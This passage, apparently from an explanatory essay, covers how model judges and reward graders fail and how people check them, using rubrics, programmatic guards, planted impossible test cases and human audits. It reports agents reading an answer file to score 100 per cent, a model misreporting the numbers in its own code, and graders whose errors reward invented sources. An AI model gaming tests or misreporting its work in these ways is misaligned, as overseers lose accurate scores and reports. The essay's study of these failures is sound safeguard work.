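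A single criterion can still be too broad. Wahi's model judge rated software for robustness on a five-point scale and gave four points to a program that used up memory until it crashed. The human expert gave it one. With a narrower question, such as "Does the program release the memory it uses?", tidy code would have been less likely to mislead the judge.

The argument for separate criteria is stronger when the scores serve as rewards. Suppose the grader of invented sources scores ten criteria worth a tenth of a point each, and only one of them wrongly rewards the invention. With τ at 0.2, the share of answers with an invented source would rise from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, instead of 75 per cent. If an impressive citation misled the grader on five of the ten, the share would reach about 20 per cent. Separate criteria therefore protect training only if the grader's errors on them are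 independent. Splitting the reward also weakens the incentive for any good behaviour that only one criterion measures.

### Checks on the judge

Wahi's solution is to give the judge only an advisory role. Before a model reviews any change to the instructions, a program checks that the change is small, that the output format still works, and that the new text contains no instruction to read files the agent should not access. If the program rejects a change, the judge cannot override it. After approval, the system runs the new instructions and reverts to the old ones if the pass rate falls. In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped 13 changes, six of them because results got worse. One change would have cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

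One of Wahi's checks is to plant impossible test cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a faulty test case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, which an agent doing the analysis honestly would not do. Some agents passed the case and scored 100 per cent on the whole test because they had found a file with the answers. Without access to files, one of these agents scored 68.1 per cent.

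Fixed checks cannot judge meaning. In another case, the model judge failed an agent for not reporting a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged an illegal 36-month contract term. Wahi lists no proven remedy for such misplaced priorities. Rewriting the judge's scoring rules did not help on the software test either. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores by only five projects, from 23 to 28 of 54, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

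People therefore still have to audit a judge's verdicts, and a quick look may not be enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used model graders to search 50,000 user prompts for unwanted behaviour, and warned that many of the flags were probably false. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes flags that looked false but were correct. The blogger skimmed cases that a grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, and at first blamed bugs in the grader. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. If auditors had recorded their first impressions as reference labels, the correct grader would have looked faulty, and the developers might have retrained it to ignore the cheating.

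### What people still have to decide

Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority helps show which parts of this process a more accurate model could take over. Whether an answer cites a real source is a question of fact, and a model that answers it more reliably than people do is the better annotator. How much a real source should count relative to a clear explanation is a value judgment, and so is the choice of Ding and colleagues' two weights. A model can calculate who gains and who loses under each setting of the weights, but it cannot learn from the labels how much priority a group ought to have.

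People also have to decide what the principles or rubric should contain, which errors are serious enough to stop training, and who may change these rules later. A model could draft a rubric or predict what the public would choose, but its output would only be evidence for the people who decide.

The reversed labels in Xu and colleagues' experiment show how easily a technical step can settle such a question. If the annotators were reporting facts, a label that contradicts the general pattern is often a mistake, and reversing it may improve the data. If they were saying which answer they would rather receive, the same step overrules a quarter of their choices because they differ from the majority's. The reward model's scores look the same in both cases, so developers have to decide whether to treat the labels as facts or preferences before correcting them.
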